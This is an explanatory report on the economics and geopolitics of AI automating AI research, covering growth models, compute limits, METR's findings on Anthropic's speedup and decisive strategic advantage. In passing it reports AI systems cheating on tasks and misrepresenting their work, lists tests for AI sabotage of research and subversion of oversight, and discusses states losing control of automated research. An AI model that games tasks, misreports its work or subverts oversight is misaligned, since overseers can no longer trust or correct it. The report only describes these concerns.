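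Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, has a different objection, that the standard law treats researchers as interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. He separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research AI gets from a unit of compute on those tasks. In his model, acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute is spread over more and more tasks.

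Using data on recent AI progress, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a threshold of 1 for each. The 95 per cent interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. When he repeatedly drew the uncertain quantities at random, acceleration sustained itself in 49 per cent of the draws. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined, and published estimates of that rate differ by up to a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

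The 49 per cent figure suggests that diminishing returns alone neither rule out self-sustaining acceleration nor make it likely. It is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the model leaves out the compute that laboratories need for training and experiments.

### Experiments need hardware

Twenty million automated researchers would need to run experiments, but their laboratory would have no more chips for this than before. This objection to compounding is strongest if research labour and compute are complements, meaning that more of one achieves little without more of the other. If they are substitutes, a laboratory with better researchers can manage with fewer or smaller experiments.

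Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether compute and researchers are substitutes or complements from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more the companies shifted from staff to compute in response, the easier it must be to replace one with the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

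Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model. When they measured compute as a raw quantity, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. When they instead measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models, the elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

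In the first version, better software also lets a laboratory run more experiments with the same compute, so automated researchers would get more of both inputs. In the second version it doesn't, because experiments have to keep up with the leading model, and the same software advance lets the laboratory train a more powerful one. If the laboratory had enough compute for three near-full-size experiments before the advance, it still has enough for only three. To get past this limit, automated researchers would have to learn more from small experiments. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, as Chan and colleagues note, and automated researchers might become better at this.

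The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that if this ratio has changed a lot, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

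Even a compromise between the two versions counts against an explosion. Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which extra labour always helps but compute accounts for about two-thirds of research output. A laboratory that could increase only its labour would get a third of the returns it would get from increasing both. That would reduce their estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.4–0.6, well below the threshold.

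AI could speed up software progress a great deal even if it fell short of the threshold. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a formula in which labour and compute are mild complements. In that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. That ceiling rules out runaway growth but allows a tenfold acceleration, which would fit a year of progress into about five weeks. A government therefore cannot dismiss acceleration programs just because compute would eventually limit them.

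Compute is still the most serious objection to self-sustaining acceleration, since ordinary assumptions about it are enough to bring r below 1. To get better evidence, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing how often algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. But tests at the largest scale would need as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few organizations could run them.

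### Data and tasks that still need people

Language models learned mainly from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of this text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Laboratories have partly got around this limit in mathematics and programming. A model attempts a problem, a computer checks the answer, and the model learns from the result without a person writing an example. Much of AI research suits this method, because an automated researcher can change training code and measure whether it runs faster.

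The method works less well where nobody can check answers quickly. Ord notes that performance may level off in areas without a clear automatic way to judge quality. An acceleration program could then produce systems that improve steadily at programming and at making models more efficient, but much more slowly at diplomacy or biology. The effect on the loop itself depends on how much past progress came from better data. Ho and Whitfill think an explosion would be less likely if most of it did, and they list this among the questions that experiments should settle.

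Some research tasks, such as choosing a direction for the whole laboratory, may also resist automation and limit the gains from automating the rest. With the degree of complementarity Tadepalli assumes in his model, if AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited automated labour raises research output only about sixfold. If AI can do 90 per cent, the ceiling rises to about 370-fold. Growth therefore depends on how quickly the remaining human share shrinks, and it can accelerate without full automation.

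Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of the wider economy. In their model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth as long as automation advances fast enough. In one simulation, they fully automated software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. This is weaker support for a software explosion, because the model also includes progress in hardware and the extra research that a richer economy can pay for. An acceleration program working with a fixed stock of chips would have neither. There is also no good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

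### The time one cycle takes

Growth laws describe improvement as continuous, but laboratories improve models in steps. Someone has to find an advance, test it and train the next model before the benefits reach the workforce. A full training run can take months, and a larger workforce does not make it finish sooner.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that past advances in algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient, so laboratories could keep shortening both. Laboratories can also improve a finished model several times without training a new one. However, if an advance doubles the efficiency of training, a laboratory can produce an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but it cannot get the full benefit of both. Chan and colleagues say they have no direct evidence on how far either method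 can go.

Ord thinks that the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, deserves much more attention. He illustrates this with a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, they now work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. In this model, infinitely many doublings take a total of four years.

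Solomonoff's series reaches infinity only because the cycles become arbitrarily short. Ord proves that if cycles have any minimum length, capabilities cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each cycle improves them. In the table's case of r = 1.5, the doubling times would also become arbitrarily short if the trend continued. They would add up to about 29 months, and the twentieth doubling would take just over two days. A laboratory that still had to wait for training runs could not keep to that schedule.

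Ord says that probably nobody in the field expects literally infinite growth. His result matters more for the shape of an acceleration that falls short of that. He thinks it plausible that growth would speed up while automation shortened the cycle from human to machine pace, then settle at a much faster but steady rate. It would later level off as AI approached a ceiling, such as the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. That ceiling could be well below the greatest intelligence that is physically possible.

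If this view is right, a permanent runaway is less likely, but the early phase is still a concern because a program could make years' worth of progress before its cycles reached their minimum length. Chan and colleagues judge that current productivity gains are still too small for the loop to sustain itself.

### Why medicine moves at a different pace

AI also speeds up research in other fields. Medicine is a useful comparison because finding treatments is arguably as good a use of AI as any. Chan and colleagues list drug development among the fields in which maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more research effort. Medicine therefore shares AI's problem of diminishing returns, but two other features also slow its progress.

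Most of the work of getting a new drug to patients happens outside a computer. A company that has found a promising drug must test it on patients, wait for the results, obtain a regulator's approval and then persuade doctors to prescribe it. Suppose the whole process, including the laboratory work, takes ten years, three of them in the laboratory. If AI cut the laboratory work to a month, the drug would still take about seven years to reach patients. Chan and colleagues make the same point about vaccines. AI may design one faster, but people still have to manufacture, distribute and administer it.

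AI laboratories also face delays, such as the time training runs take, so this is a difference of degree. The more important difference is that a new treatment, like hybrid corn, does not do research, so developing the next drug takes as many chemists and trials as it would have without the new treatment. In the growth law, A rises but L stays the same.

The effect is large even if ideas are equally hard to find in both fields. With the exponents from the r = 1.5 case and a first doubling of six months, but a fixed number of researchers, the five doublings take 6, 9.5, 15, 24 and 38 months. The total is nearly eight years, compared with 20 months when the AI produced is added to the research workforce. A first doubling of six months is far too fast for medicine, but using the same starting pace in both cases isolates the loop's effect.

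Medicine also has feedback loops, but they are weaker than the one in AI research. Sales of one drug pay for research on another, and some inventions, such as better microscopes, are tools for further research, but people still have to do that research. If an acceleration program succeeded, its models could take over part of the medical research too, and treatments would probably arrive sooner. The added workforce would come from AI research, however, and clinical trials would still take as long as patients' bodies need to respond.

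## How much AI research AI does today

By the autumn of 2026, at least one leading developer was probably using AI to improve its models much faster than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and published its conclusions on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speedup to the use of AI. Both estimates are very uncertain.

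AI companies had already published more dramatic figures for how much of their work AI does. What each figure measures matters, because AI can do a large share of the work without changing the pace of progress much.

### Code and research tasks

Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the code merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note. Google says that AI generates half of its new code.

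These shares do not measure how much work people have stopped doing. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If AI wrote 80 per cent of that code, contributors still wrote about 1.6 times as much as before, and if it wrote 90 per cent, they wrote about 0.8 times as much. In both cases, most of the AI-written code was additional to what people used to write, and some of it may be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

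In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as engineering. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For example, an engineer working at AL3 might tell Claude which part of a training program to rewrite, then check each change herself. At AL4 she might ask it to find out why training is slow and return later to find the problem fixed and the fix tested.

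Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and engineering in August 2026. That share had risen steeply, from less than 1 per cent in February according to Mint, or from 1 per cent in March according to Chan, Winter and colleagues. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work in August, but it did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

The precise percentage makes the method look more reliable than it is. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledged that its own models had assigned the ratings. A model that overestimated Claude's part in a project would inflate the index. Staff may also have described their use of AI more fully in August than in February. An outside team could check for both problems by rating a sample of the same records.

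### How well AI does the work

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic reported in June that METR had found a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. That is near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks, so time horizons can no longer show whether the best models improved faster during 2026.

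A model with a long time horizon can also fail often. In their March 2026 paper on measuring automation, Chan, Padarath and colleagues noted that the most advanced model at the time could complete tasks with 80 per cent reliability only if an expert programmer could do them in about 1 hour and 10 minutes. Someone who hands a two-day project to a model needs to know how often the result will be wrong and how long it will take to find out.

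OpenAI made a stronger claim about research in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), reporting that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's research priorities. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that today's AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work or fail to complete it, so people have to step in. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

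Test scores are a poor guide to work that is less carefully defined than the tests. Chan, Padarath and colleagues pointed out that the tests in use at the time mainly covered software engineering, rather than generating and choosing research ideas. Real research also has vaguer goals, takes longer and gives messier feedback than a test. Rising scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it still is.

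There is some evidence that AI can work with ideas too. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. In some situations, AI systems have also been better than human experts at predicting which ideas would work. These results suggest that AI has begun to acquire research taste, but getting a paper into a workshop is much easier than making an advance that a company would build into its next model.

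### Why faster researchers need not mean faster progress

Researchers who use AI generally believe that it helps them a great deal. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said, in informal Slack polls and interviews, that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

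METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. It also had reason to be careful about its own survey, because METR's staff, who knew that people had overestimated AI's help in earlier cases, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Experiments should be more reliable, but they have become harder to run. METR tried to time software developers working with and without AI. METR (2026) said in *its February 2026 update* that the results had become unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The experiment probably lost developers whom AI helps most, so it likely underestimated how much time AI saves. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how much time each task had taken.

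Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in merged code to estimate how much coding agents increased the output of Anthropic's researchers. He tried several standard economic models, and in all of them the agents alone more than doubled output. However, he assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before. If the agents write longer programs for less important purposes, the true gain is smaller. Kwa noted that some of his colleagues disagreed.

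Even a large gain in one task can have a modest effect on the whole job. Suppose a researcher spends 40 per cent of her time writing code and the rest choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, work that used to take 100 hours takes 64, and she is about 1.6 times as productive. If AI wrote the code instantly, she would still be less than 1.7 times as productive. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

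Compute also limits the company's gains. In the case that Ho and Whitfill considered, compute accounts for about two-thirds of research output. If AI doubled every researcher's productivity but the company had no more chips for experiments, output would rise by only about 26 per cent. If AI made every researcher 12 times as productive, output would be about 2.3 times as high. That is close to METR's estimate of the speedup, but the match may be a coincidence because both the 12 and the two-thirds are uncertain.

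Two other effects can hide AI's contribution. Some of the added research only makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and an improvement that Claude finds in August may not affect a model's scores until after the next full training run.

### Whether models are improving faster

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' results on many tests into a single score. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The growth sped up at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and put more emphasis on reinforcement learning.

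Automated research is unlikely to have caused the 2024 acceleration, because AI was still writing very little of Anthropic's code at the time. A faster pace therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause. There was also no obvious second acceleration when AI took over most of the coding at Anthropic. Fist and colleagues noted that, as of August 2026, Epoch's tests still showed no recent speedup.

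METR got a different result from Anthropic's own version of the index. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi that quotes METR's report at length, scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which means AI that develops its own successors.

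Unreleased models explain part of the difference. METR had scores for three internal models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's estimate, published in the document accompanying its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 because it left out the newest of the three. Thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Epoch also tracks the best score from any company, so one developer can speed up without changing Epoch's trend.

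METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation for the speedup. Its estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speedup is much less certain. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI accounts for the rest of the doubling. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI mainly sped up research by assisting people and could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

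The speedup may be smaller than METR's central estimate, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report two of METR's reasons for caution. The index relies on tasks that a computer or language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. The earlier figures may also understate how fast Anthropic was improving before October 2025, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

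Outsiders cannot check most of this and have to rely on METR's judgment. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models. It has still criticized Anthropic's reports. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying in November that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

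METR's finding also surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote in the spring that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

On this evidence, acceleration programs already exist. At Anthropic, AI does a substantial part of the research and engineering, and about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. The company's purpose is harder to establish, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for developers to slow the improvement of their models. But in a sample week in July, safety work used only about 6 per cent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent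 of the compute for AI-driven research. Unless those shares have changed a great deal since, most of the automated research serves other purposes, most obviously making better models.

A doubled pace could be a single gain from better tools, and it does not mean that progress is self-sustaining yet. Drawing on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which appeared in July, Chan, Winter and colleagues judged that the loop could not yet sustain itself. They add that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold at which it could. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in that conclusion. Thezvi goes further, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One change of pace is a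 poor basis for that forecast, because it cannot show whether the next change will be larger or smaller.

### The data that would settle it

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators of how far automation has gone and how it affects progress and human oversight.

| Source of the data | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for behaviour that developers did not intend; yearly reductions in the compute needed for a given performance |
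| Staff surveys | Use of AI and reported gains in productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work at different levels of human review; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| Company accounts and rules | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; division of compute between activities; compute as a share of research spending; actions that AI may take with or without approval |

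The fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is the most direct evidence of how fast AI research is advancing. If a model can match last year's score with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Unlike the score of a company's best model, this measure does not directly improve when the company buys more chips. But it does not show whether AI caused the gain, since the company might have hired more researchers or run more experiments.

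To separate those causes, an analyst would also need to know the number of human researchers and how compute was divided between experiments and AI agents that do research. Suppose a company's staff and experiments stayed about the same for a year while it ran five times as many agents. If efficiency then improved faster than before, AI would be the likely reason. If it improved at the old rate, the agents would have added little, or would only have made up for ideas getting harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues say researchers need a similar breakdown of spending to estimate the returns to research effort.

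Some other indicators are easier to collect but more ambiguous. Compute's share of research spending should rise as AI replaces staff, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive. AI's scores on research tasks can show that automation has become possible, but not whether it has happened. Records of how researchers spend their time would help show whether it has. If Claude really leads a quarter of the work, staff should be writing less code and spending more time checking it. Counts of defects in the work Claude leads would show whether that work is good enough to keep.

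Much of this information already exists inside Anthropic. METR saw historical data on Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, staff size, compute use and spending on agents. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He also promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

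McCandlish's objection is reasonable for technical details but applies less to totals. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies could tell governments in confidence how they divide their compute and what share of their spending goes to it, perhaps to be published as industry averages. Such averages would also cover companies that METR's report does not. For OpenAI, the public evidence is still largely what the company has chosen to publish about its research intern.

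## When a lead in AI would be decisive

A company that starts improving its models twice as fast, as Anthropic may have done, pulls ahead of rivals that have not sped up. Other states have reason to fear that lead only if someone can use it to gain power over them. Most technological leads bring higher profits or somewhat better weapons, and rivals adjust to them.

### A very high bar

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The level needed can rise over time. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy, perhaps including safety from any attack by others.

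Even a monopoly on the atomic bomb may not have been enough to dominate the world, though nobody can prove it either way. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it alone had the weapon. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

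Economic leadership falls well short of a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but American wealth has not stopped it from developing nuclear weapons.

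An ordinary military edge isn't enough either, because a rival with worse stealth aircraft may have better missiles. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). But he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be an exception.

### What makes a technology strategic

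Governments call many technologies strategic when they only mean that they are important. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a stricter test:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is how much the asset contributes to a country's economic or military strength. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those making the decisions, so companies and military services left alone will handle the asset badly. Nationalization here means the extent to which those costs and benefits fall on one country rather than on its rivals as well, not state ownership.

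Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but most states can easily make or buy them. Basic medical research is important and benefits many people who did not pay for it, but those people include the citizens of rival states. Ding and Dafoe think such research may still deserve public support, even though it gives no country much advantage over its rivals.

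"The Logic of Strategic Assets" describes three ways in which an asset can become strategic. Under the cumulative logic, early leaders build up advantages that keep others out, as makers of aircraft engines do. Under the infrastructure logic, an asset such as the railways improves much of the economy, but its inventors capture only part of the gain. Under the dependency logic, a country relies on a few suppliers that an enemy could cut off. In the First World War, the British blockade stopped Germany from importing the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives.

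All three logics apply to AI, but Ding and Dafoe considered the infrastructure logic the most central because AI could transform so many industries. The use of AI in hospitals and freight companies fits that logic. An acceleration program fits the cumulative logic better. In the 1980s and 1990s, American officials protected supercomputers more actively than steel, partly because experience with one generation of supercomputers helped a company build the next. Automated AI research would strengthen that effect, since each generation of models would help to build the next.

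An asset has to be much more than strategic to be decisive. Oil is strategic in all three ways, but no country has dominated the world by controlling it.

### From faster research to a strategic monopoly

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from people who expect AI to give its leader much more power than oil ever gave anyone. The paper calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect AI systems to take over the leader's AI research, extending its lead until nobody can close it. The leader would use its superior systems to develop new weapons, such as drone swarms and defences against nuclear missiles. With these it could disable its rivals' forces quickly and with little loss to itself, then shut down every other AI program to make its position permanent.

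Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish between two outcomes. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure, but could not escape nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome its rivals' nuclear forces, for example by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher. Only a strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition.

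Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI research that runs without people could lead to a strategic monopoly. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. If these copies made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would take a year. They argue that even a less than explosive acceleration might be enough to outpace rivals.

The leader must also remain in control of its systems. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state that ran this process at full speed would probably lose control of it, and then no state would hold the advantage. The dominance doctrine depends on a claim about safety, that the leader can keep control, as well as a claim about power.

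### What a six-month lead is worth

If research makes software three times as efficient each year, a follower that is six months behind has software that is less efficient by a factor of 3^0.5, or about 1.7. The follower could make up the difference by using 1.7 times as many chips.

If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, and the factor would be 3^5, or 243. The follower would still be six months behind, but it would need 243 times as many chips to keep up.

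| Pace of progress | Four months behind | Six months behind | One year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Twice as fast | 2.1 | 3 | 9 |
| Ten times as fast | 39 | 243 | 59,049 |

Doubling the pace of AI research has a modest effect. The lead becomes hard to overcome only if the acceleration is much greater than METR reported at Anthropic. Whether AI research can speed up that much depends on the returns to research effort and the supply of compute.

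These figures measure software efficiency rather than power. A leader with 243 times the efficiency could run many more AI researchers, or the same number at much lower cost, but it would not have 243 times the income or missiles. In KatjaGrace's discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became 1,000 times as productive. Today's leading developers spend far more than a billion dollars, so they start closer to that scale, but they would still have to convert the extra output into something rivals could not withstand.

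The lead might not last, either. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in the dominance doctrine expect the gap to keep growing once AI does the research. It does if progress keeps accelerating. If progress settles at ten times today's pace, a follower that makes the same transition six months later stays behind by a factor of 243. If software eventually reaches a limit, the follower catches up.

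For example, suppose software can become only 1,000 times as efficient as it was when the leader automated its research. If progress runs at ten times today's pace, the leader reaches that limit after about seven and a half months, and the follower reaches it six months later. The gap is widest for only about six weeks, from six months until the leader reaches the limit, and then closes. The leader would have to use its advantage almost at once or lose it.

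### Whether rivals can copy the leader

The calculation assumes that the follower must make every discovery itself. But rivals can learn from published research, use models whose developers have released the weights (the numbers set during training), or steal what they need. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best of these open models trailed the leading ones by about four months.

Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch to investors which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. The short lag in Epoch AI's estimate suggests that this has not happened so far. But if progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lag would mean a 39-fold gap rather than a 1.4-fold one, so a constant lag in time is less reassuring than it looks. The estimate also leaves out any lead a company gains by keeping its best model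 for its own research.

In AI, open software has made it hard to keep knowledge inside one country. Ding reports that Google and Facebook released their main deep learning frameworks to everyone, and that the Chinese government encouraged its companies to use such software. According to a 2018 Chinese government white paper, two-thirds of the world's open-source AI developers were in the United States. Leading laboratories could publish less, but they would still have to stop employees from taking their knowledge elsewhere.

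Theft could close the gap much faster. Ding and Dafoe cite research finding that much of the knowledge behind stealth fighters lies in the collective memory of the American military, so a rival could not get it by stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers. A finished AI model is much easier to move because its weights are a file. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their algorithms. China might also steal a copy of the automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. His case for a decisive lead therefore depends on much better security than he thought the laboratories had.

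A rival that stole a leading developer's model would still need chips to run it. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimated that one leading developer would have the hardware to run roughly 20 million automated researchers. A rival with a tenth of that hardware could run two million. The rival would start with equally capable AI but then fall behind again, assuming that more researchers and experiments bring faster progress.

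Export controls are meant to keep that hardware gap open. Ding and Dafoe point out that controls on chipmaking machines could hurt American firms, which had about half the world market for the machines. If those firms lost their Chinese customers, Japanese and European competitors could gain sales and experience.

The gap in hardware may not be permanent either. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected China to make large numbers of adequate AI chips within a few years and perhaps to build power plants faster than the United States. He estimated that Huawei's chips were two to three times worse for the money than comparable Nvidia chips. At today's pace of software progress, a threefold disadvantage in hardware is equivalent to being a year behind in software. At ten times that pace, it is equivalent to being about five weeks behind. Somewhat worse hardware would therefore matter less during a rapid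 acceleration than starting late, although having too few chips could prevent a rival from accelerating at all.

### From better models to better weapons

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, with technology he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that if AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

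The comparison shows that a state does not need magical weapons to win overwhelmingly. But the coalition had already built its guided bombs and better tank sights and trained soldiers to use them. A state that had only designed such weapons a few months before the war would have fought with its old ones. Fearon stresses that an idea almost always takes time to reach the field, because somebody has to build factories, test equipment and change how forces operate.

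Militaries can also waste a technical lead. Ding and Dafoe describe how Germany had better radar than Britain in the 1930s, but its navy, which had begun the work, shared nothing with the air force. British bombers raided Germany two days after Britain declared war. German radar detected them, but no fighters took off because nobody had connected the radar units to the fighter units. The British used their less advanced radar in a single air defence system that sent standardized updates on the number and course of enemy aircraft.

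The American military had a similar problem with software. By the mid-1980s its weapons used about 400 programming languages and variants. The Pentagon tried to make the services adopt a common language, Ada, but they resisted, and the Air Force sent nobody to a conference on the new standards. Superintelligent systems might give better advice about reorganization than the Pentagon had then, but it would still help only if commanders accepted it.

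Aschenbrenner expects AI to remove much of this delay by automating labour, including the work of building robots, in factories that would multiply rapidly. If so, the leader could outproduce its rivals as well as outthink them. But the argument then also depends on this industrial expansion, which would probably take years rather than months. Rivals would see the factories going up and could use that time to copy the software.

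Cyberattacks are the clearest exception because they need no new factories. A model that found weaknesses in a rival's military networks could be useful as soon as its owner had tested it. Fearon thinks a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's communications could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least in the short run, though he does not know whether such an ability is realistic. He also notes that if both sides used cyberattacks heavily, each could become less confident that its own operations would work, and so less willing to start a war.

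Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Readers in KatjaGrace's discussion had raised the same example and disagreed about what it proves. A few hundred Spaniards brought down an empire, but with help from many local rebels and from diseases to which the Spaniards were immune. The comparison supports the idea that a small, well-placed force can win, but it is weak evidence that technology alone is enough.

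A company with a large lead would also have to contend with governments. Christiano thought that governments were much more likely to seize the assets of an economically dominant firm than such a firm was to seize the world's assets. Any decisive advantage may therefore go to the state with authority over the company, or depend on how far the two cooperate.

### Nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner claims that the leader in AI could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they were used. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. If he is right, a lead in AI could remove the protection that nuclear weapons have given states for decades.

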